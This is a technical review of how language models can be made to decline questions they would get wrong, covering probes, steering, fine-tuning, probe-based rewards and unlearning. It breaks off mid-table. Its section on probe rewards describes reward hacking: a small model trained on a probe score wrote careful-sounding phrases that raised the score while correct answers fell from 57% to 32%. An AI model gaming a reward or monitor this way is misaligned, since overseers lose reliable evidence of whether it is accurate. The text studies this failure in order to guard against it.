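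The developer can calibrate each subject separately, but this takes more labelled questions. A 5% limit requires at least 19 per subject. With fewer, the formula gives a value above 5% even if the model makes no errors, so the system has to decline everything. A 1% limit requires at least 99. The developer also has to know which subjects to separate, and confident errors may cluster in one the developer didn't think of.

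### Tests that reward guessing

Companies compare models by their test scores, so the tests' scoring rules influence how readily models guess. Most tests don't penalize errors, which puts the break-even point for guessing at zero confidence. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. If the model guesses a date, it has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, but if it says it doesn't know, it gets none.

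*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that response below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but a penalty of 0.1 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When prompted to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from declining and not from knowing less.

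The same problem can discourage developers from adopting safeguards. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the average score with $k = 1$ from 0.43 to 0.52 but lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a company that ranks its models by accuracy would reject the change.

To fix this, they propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. With the rule stated, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty they tried, including zero, where they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

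The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher. Telling a model the threshold is therefore a poor substitute for applying a threshold to a calibrated score.

Some tests have changed since then. Jackson and colleagues cite the 2025 preprint as a reason for creating AA-Omniscience, which deducts a point for each wrong answer. Only 3 of the 36 models in their first results scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth with a score of zero. This is a good reason to report coverage alongside any such score.

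In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the best scores are far above zero, and the penalty changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but it ranks third with a score of 46, behind Gemini 4 Carbon with 54. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal test from the company Harvey is stricter and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination.

The change is only partial. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, the break-even point is roughly $1/(1 + 2m - h)$, where $m$ is the share of questions the model doesn't get right and $h$ is its hallucination rate. A model with 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate gains from guessing when it is more than 41% sure. A model with 65% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate has to be more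 than 83% sure. Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a difficult exam that the firm still grades on accuracy alone.

### When to look the answer up

Besides answering or declining, many systems can use *retrieval*, which means fetching a passage from the web or a database and giving it to the model along with the question. A low score from a probe, or from a measure like Internal Confidence, can trigger the search.

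Suppose a search leads to a right answer 70% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time and a decline otherwise, and the delay costs 0.05 points. Its average value is

$$v = 0.70 - 0.05k - 0.05$$

or 0.60 points when $k = 1$ and 0.20 when $k = 9$. Answering from memory now has to beat $v$ instead of zero, which raises the threshold to $(k+v)/(1+k)$. That is 80% instead of 50% for $k = 1$, and 92% instead of 90% for $k = 9$. In this example, retrieval changes the decision most when errors are cheap, because the model was already declining most uncertain questions when they were expensive.

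If 10% of searches led to wrong answers, the value of searching with $k = 9$ would be −0.25, and the system would do better to decline. It therefore needs one signal for whether the model knows the answer and, after a search, another for whether the passage contains it.

### Whether the passage contains the answer

A passage can be on the right topic without answering the question. One in SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions based on Wikipedia, says that Norman architecture in England came before the Early Gothic. The question asks what came after the Early Gothic, which the passage doesn't say.

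In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B that separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones. They computed candidate directions by taking the difference between the two groups' average activations at each layer and each formatting token after the prompt. They then added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the chance of the reply "unanswerable".

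With an ordinary prompt, Llama declined 30% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions. Telling it to say when the passage lacked the answer raised this to 57%, while the direction identified 80%. A trained classifier did about as well as the direction on SQuAD. But when Lavi and colleagues applied each method to a new set of questions, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2% across four sets, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

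The cut-off transferred much less reliably than the direction. The Llama results illustrate this for transfer between SQuAD and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. F1 here is an average over answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Direction and cut-off from | Tested on | Unanswerable questions caught | F1 | Caught with a new cut-off | F1 with a new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
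| MuSiQue | SQuAD | 18.5% | 51.0 | 78.1% | 82.5 |
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | 97.9% | 48.6 | 76.7% | 77.0 |

In the first row, the old cut-off let most unanswerable questions through. In the second, it caught nearly all of them, but the low F1 shows that it also rejected many answerable ones. In both cases the score still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, and resetting the cut-off on labelled questions from the new set fixed most of the problem. A conformal guarantee based on the old questions would not have applied to the new ones.

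Lavi and colleagues chose each cut-off to come as close as possible to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms. This treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, so a developer who considers one worse than the other should use the break-even rule instead. Lavi and colleagues also examined 100 of the apparent mistakes and found that 26 had a wrong label in the data.

The direction works better for reading the models than for controlling them. Adding it strongly to the activations made the models decline 97% of unanswerable questions, but also 95% of answerable ones.

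Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, tested the same kind of direction on Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy in detecting whether a passage was sufficient to answer a question was 82.5% on familiar question sets and 80.2% on new ones. The accuracy of adapters trained for this task fell from 91% on familiar sets to 69% on new ones. Asking the model averaged 71%, but most of the gap between asking and using the direction came from two versions of MuSiQue. On SQuAD, both methods were 85.6% accurate.

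For new question sets, Luo and colleagues used the median score as the cut-off, which requires no labels. This works because exactly half of their test questions were unanswerable. If only 10% of a product's questions were unanswerable, a median cut-off would still reject half of all questions, including at least 44% of the answerable ones.

The full system, YOPO, is also designed to improve the answers. A small network edits the model's activations while the model processes the question, which distorts the score. On one test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit lowered the direction's AUROC from 0.919 to 0.836. Using a second network to estimate the unedited activations raised it to 0.888. The system can then answer and decide whether to decline in one pass through the model instead of two.

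On reasoning problems, YOPO doubled the share that the 1.5B model handled correctly, from 37.5% to 75.3%. That result overstates how well YOPO works, because Luo and colleagues made problems unanswerable by substituting unrelated text, which is easy to detect, and set the cut-off to match the known share of unanswerable problems. On question sets that people had labelled, the gains varied widely. With the 7B model, YOPO raised the score from 82.6% to 83.5% on SQuAD and from 62% to 85% on RepLiQA, which uses invented documents.

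Passages that contain part of the answer are probably the hardest case. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question with unrelated, partial, just enough and more than enough evidence. A model they had trained to refuse questions it was unsure of often declined correctly when evidence was missing, but it favoured answering in only 57% of cases when the evidence was sufficient. A test with only unanswerable questions would not have revealed this failure.

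None of these signals shows whether the passage is true. If a web page gives the wrong date, the passage still contains an answer, and the model will probably repeat it.

### Medical, legal and casual use

The penalties in this table are invented, and the thresholds follow from them for a system that can't search.

| Use | Penalty $k$ | Answer from memory above | Below the threshold | Cost of declining too often |
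|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, such as a drug dose | 19 | 95% | Look it up in an approved reference. If the passage lacks the answer, decline and refer the user to a pharmacist or doctor. | Patients may delay care or turn to a worse source, and clinicians may stop using the system. |
| Legal, such as a case that supports an argument | 9 | 90% | Search a case database and cite only what it returns. Otherwise decline and name what is missing. | Lawyers repeat the research by hand, and people who can't afford one may go without help. |
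| Casual, such as film trivia | 1 | 50% | Search if it is quick, or offer a guess and label it as one. | Users get annoyed and lose a little time. |

The harm a wrong answer can do also varies within a field. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry. A medical assistant could use a lower threshold for explaining an abbreviation than for stating a dose.

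A high penalty for errors doesn't always justify a high threshold. Suppose someone asks whether a symptom needs emergency care, and declining carries a 9-point penalty because the person may wait instead of calling for help. With $k = 19$, the threshold falls from 95% to 50%. To set these penalties, a developer has to estimate the harm from both unanswered questions and wrong answers, and test the system on both questions it should answer and questions it should decline.

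## Making the model act on its internal signal

A threshold lets the software around a model block an answer the model would otherwise give. The alternative is to change the model so that it declines by itself.

A model can have an internal signal that a question is unanswerable and still not decline it. In a 2026 test of Llama 3.1 8B, about 30% of the 3,369 questions had no factual answer because they asked for an opinion, a prediction or something similar. A linear probe near the middle of the model told these apart from the answerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4%, but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

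Llama also declined 27% of the answerable questions, so its refusals were almost unrelated to what the probe detected. A stronger signal didn't make it more likely to decline, either. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered scored slightly higher for unanswerability on the probe than the ones it declined.

The 97.4% probably overstates how well Llama detects gaps in its knowledge, because the wording of an unanswerable question often shows that it has no answer. Llama may also have been right to refuse some of the answerable questions, if it didn't know the answers.

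Prasad and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might not use such a signal. Inventing details is appropriate in fiction, so the model may not treat a question as a request for facts. Training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking facts takes a lot of work. Or the components that detect a missing fact may have little connection to the ones that produce the answer.

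### Steering towards abstention

Steering can force a model to act on its internal signal. For example, adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 decline almost every question about an unknown name. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examined which errors this kind of steering removes.

The experiment gave three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, films and places of varying fame, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model produced a greedy answer and five random samples per question. When none of the six was correct, a wrong greedy answer counted as a confident error if at least four samples repeated it, and as an uncertain error if at most two did.

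The steering direction was the average activation on questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average on questions with at least one. Sadeghi and Becker kept the strength low enough that it hardly changed the models' predictions on ordinary sentences. The table shows how many percentage points more of each group the models then declined:

| | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
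|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

A random direction with the same effect on ordinary sentences raised abstention on uncertain errors by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so the choice of direction matters.

The models began to decline questions they had confidently answered wrong only at steering strengths where they also withheld correct answers. At four times the strength in the table, Llama declined 40 percentage points more of the questions it had confidently answered wrong and 33 points more of those it had answered correctly. This steering withheld about 104 of its 259 confident errors and 279 of its 845 correct answers. Counting only those two groups, steering at this strength is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 2.7 times the credit for a correct one.

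This fits Cheang and colleagues' result that refusal training worked on 82% of errors weakly linked to the name but only 33% of those strongly linked to it. If a confident error resembles a correct answer inside the model, an intervention that suppresses one will tend to suppress the other.

The choice of direction may account for part of the result. The models already declined between 68% and 92% of the questions in the "no correct answer" group, so the direction mainly separates questions a model declines from questions it answers correctly. Sadeghi and Becker did not try a direction based on wrong answers alone, which might affect confident errors differently.

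Steering the model only on questions that a probe flags preserves more correct answers. In Llama, this cut the loss of correct answers from 7.5 points to 2.5 and kept 29 of the 44 points gained on uncertain errors. Weaker steering on every question gained 25 points for the same loss of correct answers. The advantage was larger in Qwen (25 points against 12) and small in Gemma (17 against 15). In Llama, a simpler flag, based on how widely the model spreads its probabilities for the first token of the answer, kept 40 points and reduced correct answers by 3.4 points. Both flags pick out uncertain errors much more often than confident ones, so neither solves the problem of confident errors.

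Steering also did little to produce right answers. When the greedy answer was wrong but one of the samples was right, steering corrected 3% to 11% of the answers, while steering in a random direction corrected 6% to 9%.

As with the name features, the best direction for detection was not the best one for steering. In a separate test on true and false answers, the probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of averages. In Gemma, the difference of averages was nearly useless as a detector (AUROC 0.60) but still changed which answers the model favoured. The gap in steering effect was smaller for "unknown", where the probe's direction was 73% to 100% as strong.

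### Building the steering into the weights

Steering requires an intervention every time the model runs. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trains one layer of the model to produce the steered activations without that intervention.

They sample ten answers to each question and call it known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They then compute $v$, the average activation on unknown questions minus the average on known ones, and set a target for each question:

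$$t(x) = \begin{cases} a(x) + \alpha v & \text{if the question is unknown} \\ a(x) - \alpha v & \text{if it is known} \end{cases}$$

Here $a(x)$ is the original activation at the last token of the question and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Training adjusts the layer to reduce the squared distance between its output and the target, which moves the activations for the two groups of questions further apart. No training example contains the words "I don't know", so the method relies on the rest of the model to turn the altered activation into a refusal.

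With CASAL, the model gave wrong answers to about 30% to 40% fewer unknown questions. With 640 training questions, it matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods that used 12,800. It also takes little compute, because training runs only one layer instead of the whole model.

On known questions, the refusal rate rose from 18.2% to 19.9% on PopQA and fell slightly on two other question sets. Accuracy on known questions dropped from 91% to 85% on PopQA but hardly changed on the other two sets.

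These tests leave out questions that the model gets right four to six times out of ten, which are the hardest to classify. The unknown group also mixes confident errors with uncertain ones, so the reduction could come mostly from errors that steering handles well.

### Fine-tuning on clear examples

The more common way to teach abstention is to fine-tune the model on written answers. In R-Tuning, a standard method, the model first answers each training question. "I don't know" then replaces the correct answer in the examples the model got wrong, and the other examples stay unchanged.

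These labels are noisy. A lucky guess teaches the model to answer a question it doesn't know, and a correct answer in the wrong format teaches it to decline a fact it does know. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use a probe to remove doubtful examples. Their method, GeoDe, has four steps:

1. Ask the model 10,000 trivia questions, and train a probe to separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
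2. Run the probe on the remaining trivia questions and measure how far each activation lies from the probe's boundary.
3. Keep the quarter of the questions that lie farthest from the boundary, on either side.
4. Fine-tune the model on these, with the correct answer for questions on the "known" side and "I don't know" for those on the other side.

An and colleagues call the boundary a *truthfulness hyperplane*. It consists of all the activations to which the probe gives a probability of exactly 50%, where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The signed distance from it is

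$$d(x) = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If activations had only two numbers and the probe had $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, then $\lVert w \rVert$ would be 5. A question with activation $(4, 2)$ would lie at a signed distance of 3 from the boundary, and its example would keep the correct answer. One at $(-1, -2)$ would lie at −3.2, and its answer would become "I don't know". One at $(1, 0.6)$ would lie at 0.08, so GeoDe would discard it. Discarding such questions makes sense because the probe is barely better than chance near the boundary, with an AUROC below 0.6 among the nearest tenth of the questions.

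An and colleagues compare methods with a reliability score from 0 to 100. It is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions correctly and one for declining unknown ones, so a model can't score well by always answering or always declining. A question counts as known if the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning. All the models were trained only on trivia, so science is an unfamiliar subject.

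| Training labels | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, science | Qwen3 8B, trivia | Qwen3 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong answer (R-Tuning) | 74.4 | 63.5 | 75.0 | 59.3 |
| Probe's prediction, all distances | 75.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 58.5 |
| Probe's prediction, farthest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.1 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 59.8 |

Replacing the answer-based labels with the probe's predictions helped Llama a little and made Qwen slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from discarding the questions near the boundary. When An and colleagues instead trained Qwen on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary, its trivia score fell to 73.2.

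A filter that doesn't use activations achieves part of the same gain. R-Tuning-01 samples ten answers per question and keeps only the questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. It scored 76.2 on trivia with Qwen, about halfway between R-Tuning and GeoDe. It also beat a version of GeoDe that reads the activation after the answer, which scored 75.6. So for Qwen on trivia, the internal classifier adds at most 1.4 points over filtering by correctness, though the classifier needs far fewer samples.

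The reliability score can also favour a model that declines too much. In a test with retrieved passages that contained the answer, the model initially got 71.2% right and 28.8% wrong. After training with the after-answer version of GeoDe, it got 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong, with a reliability of 69.3. Training on all of the probe's predictions, read before the answer, gave 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong, but a reliability of only 61.0. Under the scoring rule for setting thresholds, GeoDe is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about three times the reward for a right one.

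An and colleagues found that training a model on a larger share of "I don't know" examples leads it to give fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Fine-tuning therefore involves the same tradeoff as moving a threshold, except that changing the balance requires training the model again.

GeoDe also has a weakness with questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly. These fall far on the "known" side of the boundary, so GeoDe trains the model on their correct answers and doesn't teach it to decline similar questions. Labels based on whether the model answered correctly would at least mark them as questions to decline. Familiar subjects were also a problem in the tests: after GeoDe training with the before-answer probe, Qwen declined 94.5% of questions about invented things but only 67.6% of questions with false premises about real things.

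### Rewarding the model with probe scores

In a long answer such as a biography, the model needs to learn to correct or withdraw individual details instead of declining the whole question. *Reinforcement learning* can teach this because it only needs a score for each attempt, and it makes high-scoring attempts more likely. However, checking the facts in every attempt takes a lot of work.

Prasad and colleagues replaced most of that checking with probes, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards. It builds on their system for correcting Gemma 3 12B's text as the model writes, and it has four stages:

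1. *Detection.* Two probes flag details that are probably invented.
2. *Intervention.* Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects each flagged detail.
3. *Reward.* Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate whether Gemma has dealt with the error. Prasad and colleagues trained them to imitate the grades of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.
4. *Training.* Reinforcement learning changes Gemma's weights to make high-scoring interventions more likely.

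The reward is a product:

$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score}$$

The original Gemma reads the text and scores its legibility and relevance. If a garbled correction gets 0.95 from the probe but only 0.1 for legibility, the reward can't exceed 0.095. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues also steered the training towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

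Calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The same steps with Gemini and web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in hallucinations. This figure is for the whole system, with the probes running alongside the trained model and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each intervention. It has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
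|---|---|
| The trained model invents fewer details in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text lead to fewer inventions later on | 35 |
| Interventions repair or withdraw the flagged details | 13 |

The trained model without the probes would give a reduction of 10%, compared with about 30% for the untrained model with the probes and inserted corrections. Much of the benefit therefore comes from interrupting the model when it goes wrong, which stops it from building on its mistakes.

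The 10% does seem to be a real change in what the model writes. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6). In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

### Why the probe reads a frozen copy

During training, the learning model writes text, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes it, and the reward probes read the frozen copy's activations rather than the learning model's.

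The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so the reward depends only on the text. If they read the model being trained, training could raise the reward by changing the activations while the text stayed just as false. Prasad and colleagues also point out that training can't send corrections back through the probes, so it gets no direct information about which activations the probes would reward.

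### Does the model learn to satisfy the probe?

The main objection is that every probe makes mistakes, and training for a high score rewards the model for exploiting them as much as for being accurate. The model could learn to write true corrections, or false ones that the probe scores as true from the frozen copy's activations. Freezing the copy prevents the model from evading the probe by changing its own activations, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning to write false corrections that score well.

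Another objection is that interpretability tools should serve as a held-out test of whether a model is safe, as a comment under the LessWrong post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues. A probe that played no part in training can provide independent evidence about the model, but once training has rewarded a high probe score, that score may show only that the training worked as intended. The post argues that using model internals in training is a normal area of safety research. It leaves open whether doing so in leading models would do more good than harm, but considers it a mistake not to find out. The two positions are closer than they appear, because the comment objects mainly to selling such methods to the leading AI companies.

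Prasad and colleagues reply that, in their own run, Gemini's fact checks found fewer hallucinations after training, so the gains weren't limited to the probe's score. In a comparison based on a single training run, the reward probes also chose interventions equally well whether they read the trained model or the frozen copy. They conclude that training changed the model's behaviour far more easily than its internal representations. They accept that this could change with further training, and describe the result as only a first data point.

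A student project at Stanford provides minor evidence for the other side. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. A probe on the model's activations detected correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. When the probe's score was the only reward, its average rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 training steps, while the share of correct solutions fell from 57% to 32%.

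In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every response began to include phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "Let me analyze this step by step", whether or not the arithmetic was right. The probe had learned to associate this style with correct solutions. Multiplying the probe's score by an exact check of the answer prevented the collapse, but this method can't be used for biographies because there is no exact check for them.

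This result comes from one tiny model on one artificial task, and the set-up differed from Goodfire's. Yeung and Ramaswamy also used a reference copy, but replaced it with the latest version of the model in each round, so changes in the activations could still affect the reward. They also used the probe alone, without scores for legibility and relevance. Still, the model exploited the probe partly through the wording of its output, and freezing the copy might not have prevented that.

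Further experiments could settle much of the dispute:

| Experiment | If training improves accuracy | If training satisfies the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Train for much longer and have people check a sample of the facts | Probe scores and accuracy rise together | Probe scores keep rising while accuracy stalls or falls |
| Train a new probe on the finished model | It finds roughly the same errors as the old one | It finds errors that the old one now misses |
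| Score the finished model with a detector that had no part in training | It also reports fewer hallucinations | It reports little or no improvement |

Repeating the training with probes that read the learning model directly would show how much protection the frozen copy provides. If the model learned to evade the probes in this run but not in the original, the developers' explanation would be much more convincing.

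The person or system that checks the facts has to be independent. Gemini checked them but was not independent, because it had also labelled the training data. Prasad and colleagues checked some of the grades by hand, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The length of training matters too. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's first run, the probe's score and the model's accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps and then diverged. Prasad and colleagues stopped after 360 steps, when the share of errors that Gemma corrected was still rising.

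## Making a model decline chosen subjects as if it did not know them

A developer may want a model to decline some questions it can answer, perhaps because someone has asked the company to delete their data or because the subject is dangerous. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out chosen information.

Many unlearning methods make the true answer less likely without specifying what the model should write instead, so the model often invents something. But a model that declines questions about unfamiliar names already has an internal state that leads to "I don't know". This is true whether it declines by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, or needs a trigger. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes *activation redirection*, which aims to put the model into that state when it is asked about a chosen subject.

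### How LUNAR works

LUNAR uses three sets of prompts:

- The *forget set* contains the questions the model should stop answering.
- The *retain set* contains questions it should go on answering.
- The *reference set* contains prompts it already declines. One version has 200 questions about fictitious things, such as imaginary countries, creatures and laws. Another consists of harmful requests.

Shen and colleagues run the model on the forget and reference sets and record $m(x)$, the output of the MLP at one layer. The difference between the two averages is the *unlearning vector*:

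$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} m(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} m(x)$$

Adding $r$ to the output for a forget question moves it towards the region of the prompts that the model declines. The method uses the layer whose redirected replies are most similar to sentences that state a lack of information and least similar to sentences that refuse for unrelated reasons, such as harm. This choice matters most when the reference set consists of harmful requests, since the model might otherwise treat an ordinary contract date as dangerous.

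They then build the change into the weights, much as CASAL does for questions a model can't answer. If $\hat m(x)$ is the output after training, the loss is

$$L = \underset{x \in D_f}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert \hat m(x) - (m(x) + r)\rVert \;+\; \underset{x \in D_r}{\text{mean}}\,\lVert \hat m(x) - m(x)\rVert$$

The left-hand part pulls forget questions to their new position, and the right-hand part keeps retained questions where they were.

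Training changes only one matrix, the *down-projection*, which is the last step of the MLP at the chosen layer. Nothing non-linear follows it inside the MLP, so with squared distances and a small penalty on large weights the best matrix has an exact formula:

$$\hat W = (H^{\top}H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^{\top}A$$

Here $H$ holds the inputs to the matrix for every token in both sets, $A$ holds the target outputs and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Shen and colleagues train the matrix in small steps anyway, because inverting such a large matrix takes a lot of compute.

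### The arithmetic in two dimensions

Suppose the MLP's output had only two numbers. Two forget questions give (4, 1) and (2, 3), with an average of (3, 2). Two questions about imaginary countries give (−1, 4) and (1, 6), with an average of (0, 5). The unlearning vector is then

$$r = (0, 5) - (3, 2) = (-3, 3)$$

The targets for the forget questions are (1, 4) and (−1, 6), which have the same average as the imaginary countries. A retained question at (5, −1) keeps that point as its target.

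Before training, the first forget question is $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ from its target, and the retained question is exactly at its target. If the new matrix gives (1.3, 3.6) for the forget question and (4.7, −0.6) for the retained one, each is 0.5 from its target. The forget question has moved most of the way to its target, and the retained question has shifted slightly as a side effect.

Both forget questions moved by the same vector, so they are as far apart after the shift as before. This may help the model mention the particular thing the user asked about when it declines. The method could struggle to separate a forget question from a retained one that closely resembles it, because one matrix can move two questions differently only if its inputs for them differ.

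### Tests on invented contracts and authors

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on two sets of invented facts, so that the models could not have learned the answers in their original training. PISTOL has 20 contracts between made-up companies and people, with 20 questions on each. TOFU has 200 made-up authors, with 20 questions on each. The researchers fine-tuned each model on all the facts, then tried to remove its knowledge of one contract or one author.

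Their combined measure, the *deviation score*, is

$$100 \times \sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

$F$ is the share of the true answer's words that appear in replies to forget questions, and $R$ is the same share for retained questions. A perfect score is 0. A model that repeats 5% of the forgotten words and 94% of the retained ones scores 7.8.

| Deviation score (lower is better) | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Qwen2 7B |
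|---|---|---|---|
| PISTOL, LUNAR | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| PISTOL, best other unlearning method | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| PISTOL, model retrained without the facts | 34.1 | 26.1 | 33.0 |
| TOFU, LUNAR | 14.9 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| TOFU, best other unlearning method | 15.2 | 20.2 | 25.2 |
| TOFU, model retrained without the facts | 31.7 | 32.5 | 36.1 |

On PISTOL, LUNAR's score was 2.9 to 11.7 times better than the alternatives. On TOFU the advantage was smaller, between 1.0 and 6.4 times. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the measure, because TOFU's answers are full sentences and a polite refusal shares some words with them.

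A bigger problem is that the deviation score rewards declining and does not show whether the model has lost the knowledge. The retrained model, which never saw the facts to be forgotten, scores far worse than LUNAR. Its guesses probably share words with the true answers, while a refusal shares few or none.

One question asked for the effective date of a contract between two of the companies. The true date was 06-02-1998. The model answered 06-03-2007 after gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the true answer less likely, and 05-09-2019 after negative preference optimisation. The retrained model also invented a date, 05-09-2002. After another method, the model still gave the true date. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. After LUNAR, the model replied that it could not determine the date and named both companies.

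LUNAR also worked on facts that models had learned in pretraining, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. With fictitious questions as the reference set, the replies contained none of the words in the answers to be forgotten and 86% to 99% of the words in the answers to be retained. For facts taught by fine-tuning, as in PISTOL and TOFU, harmful requests worked better as the reference set. In those cases, the model may say that it lacks the information while its activations resemble those for a safety refusal. Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models are often worse at saying they don't know, which gives LUNAR a weaker state to redirect their activations to.

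*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares an author with LUNAR, reported less favourable results when it applied LUNAR to a whole field. It used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge with four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. Accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 40.8% on the cybersecurity questions, and from 64.7% to 55.3% on the biology questions. A short list of facts seems to be a much easier target than a subject that the model has learned from many documents and can reason about.

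### Three methods that leave the weights unchanged

Several methods from 2026 intervene while the model runs and leave its weights alone.

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, put a gate in front of the intervention. They sort the forget set into clusters by topic and store the model's average activation for each cluster. A small separate encoder then compares every incoming question with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the model runs as usual. If one is, the system removes from that cluster's average whatever it shares with retained material, rescales the result to a vector $\hat v$, and turns the activation $h$ away from it:

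$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha \hat v \rVert}$$

The fraction restores the original length, so only the direction changes. In one test on Llama 3.2 1B, the gate opened for 86% of the forget questions and 1% of unrelated ones.

This method moves activations away from the subject rather than towards "I don't know", so the model may still answer instead of declining. One invented author had a florist for a father and a game developer for a mother. After the intervention, the 3-billion-parameter Llama described the mother as a florist and the father as a chef. The 1-billion-parameter model wrote only that the parents' work had influenced the author, and the 8-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer. For preventing hallucinations, most of these replies are worse than a refusal.

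Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, do aim at "I don't know". For each forget question, they record the activation after the true answer and again after an "I don't know" reply. The difference between the two averages is a direction $r$, and subtracting it pushes the model towards declining. Their main concern is to keep this from affecting other questions, so they add a correction that depends on the question's own activation $h$:

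$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\Delta P h$$

The matrix $P$ removes the directions that retained questions lie along, and $\Delta$ maps what remains to $r$. For example, suppose retained questions in two dimensions all lie along (1, 0), so $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. A retained question at (5, 0) becomes (0, 0) and gets no correction, while a forget question at (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), which $\Delta$ maps to $r$. When $\alpha$ is negative, the correction subtracts $r$.

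Real activations don't separate this neatly. Zhai and colleagues keep the 75% of directions in which retained questions are weakest, so the correction for those questions is small rather than zero. The projection is still essential. Without it, the best version they found had a utility score of 0.36 instead of 0.62. (This score combines several measures of how well the model answers other questions.)

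Reasoning models can reveal a forgotten fact in their written reasoning even if the final answer does not contain it. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) trains a small classifier to check each sentence of the reasoning. When the classifier finds a leak, the system cuts the text at that point, inserts a vector trained to make the model end its reasoning and say it doesn't know, and lets the model continue.

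When asked directly about made-up authors, a reasoning model with REDaCT declined every time and leaked no answers. The strongest earlier method for reasoning models also prevented leaks, but in at least 95% of cases it did so by turning the reasoning into gibberish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the classifier's training data and also graded the main results, so some of its mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

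| Method | Usual reply on the chosen subject | Rephrased questions | Knowledge that should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
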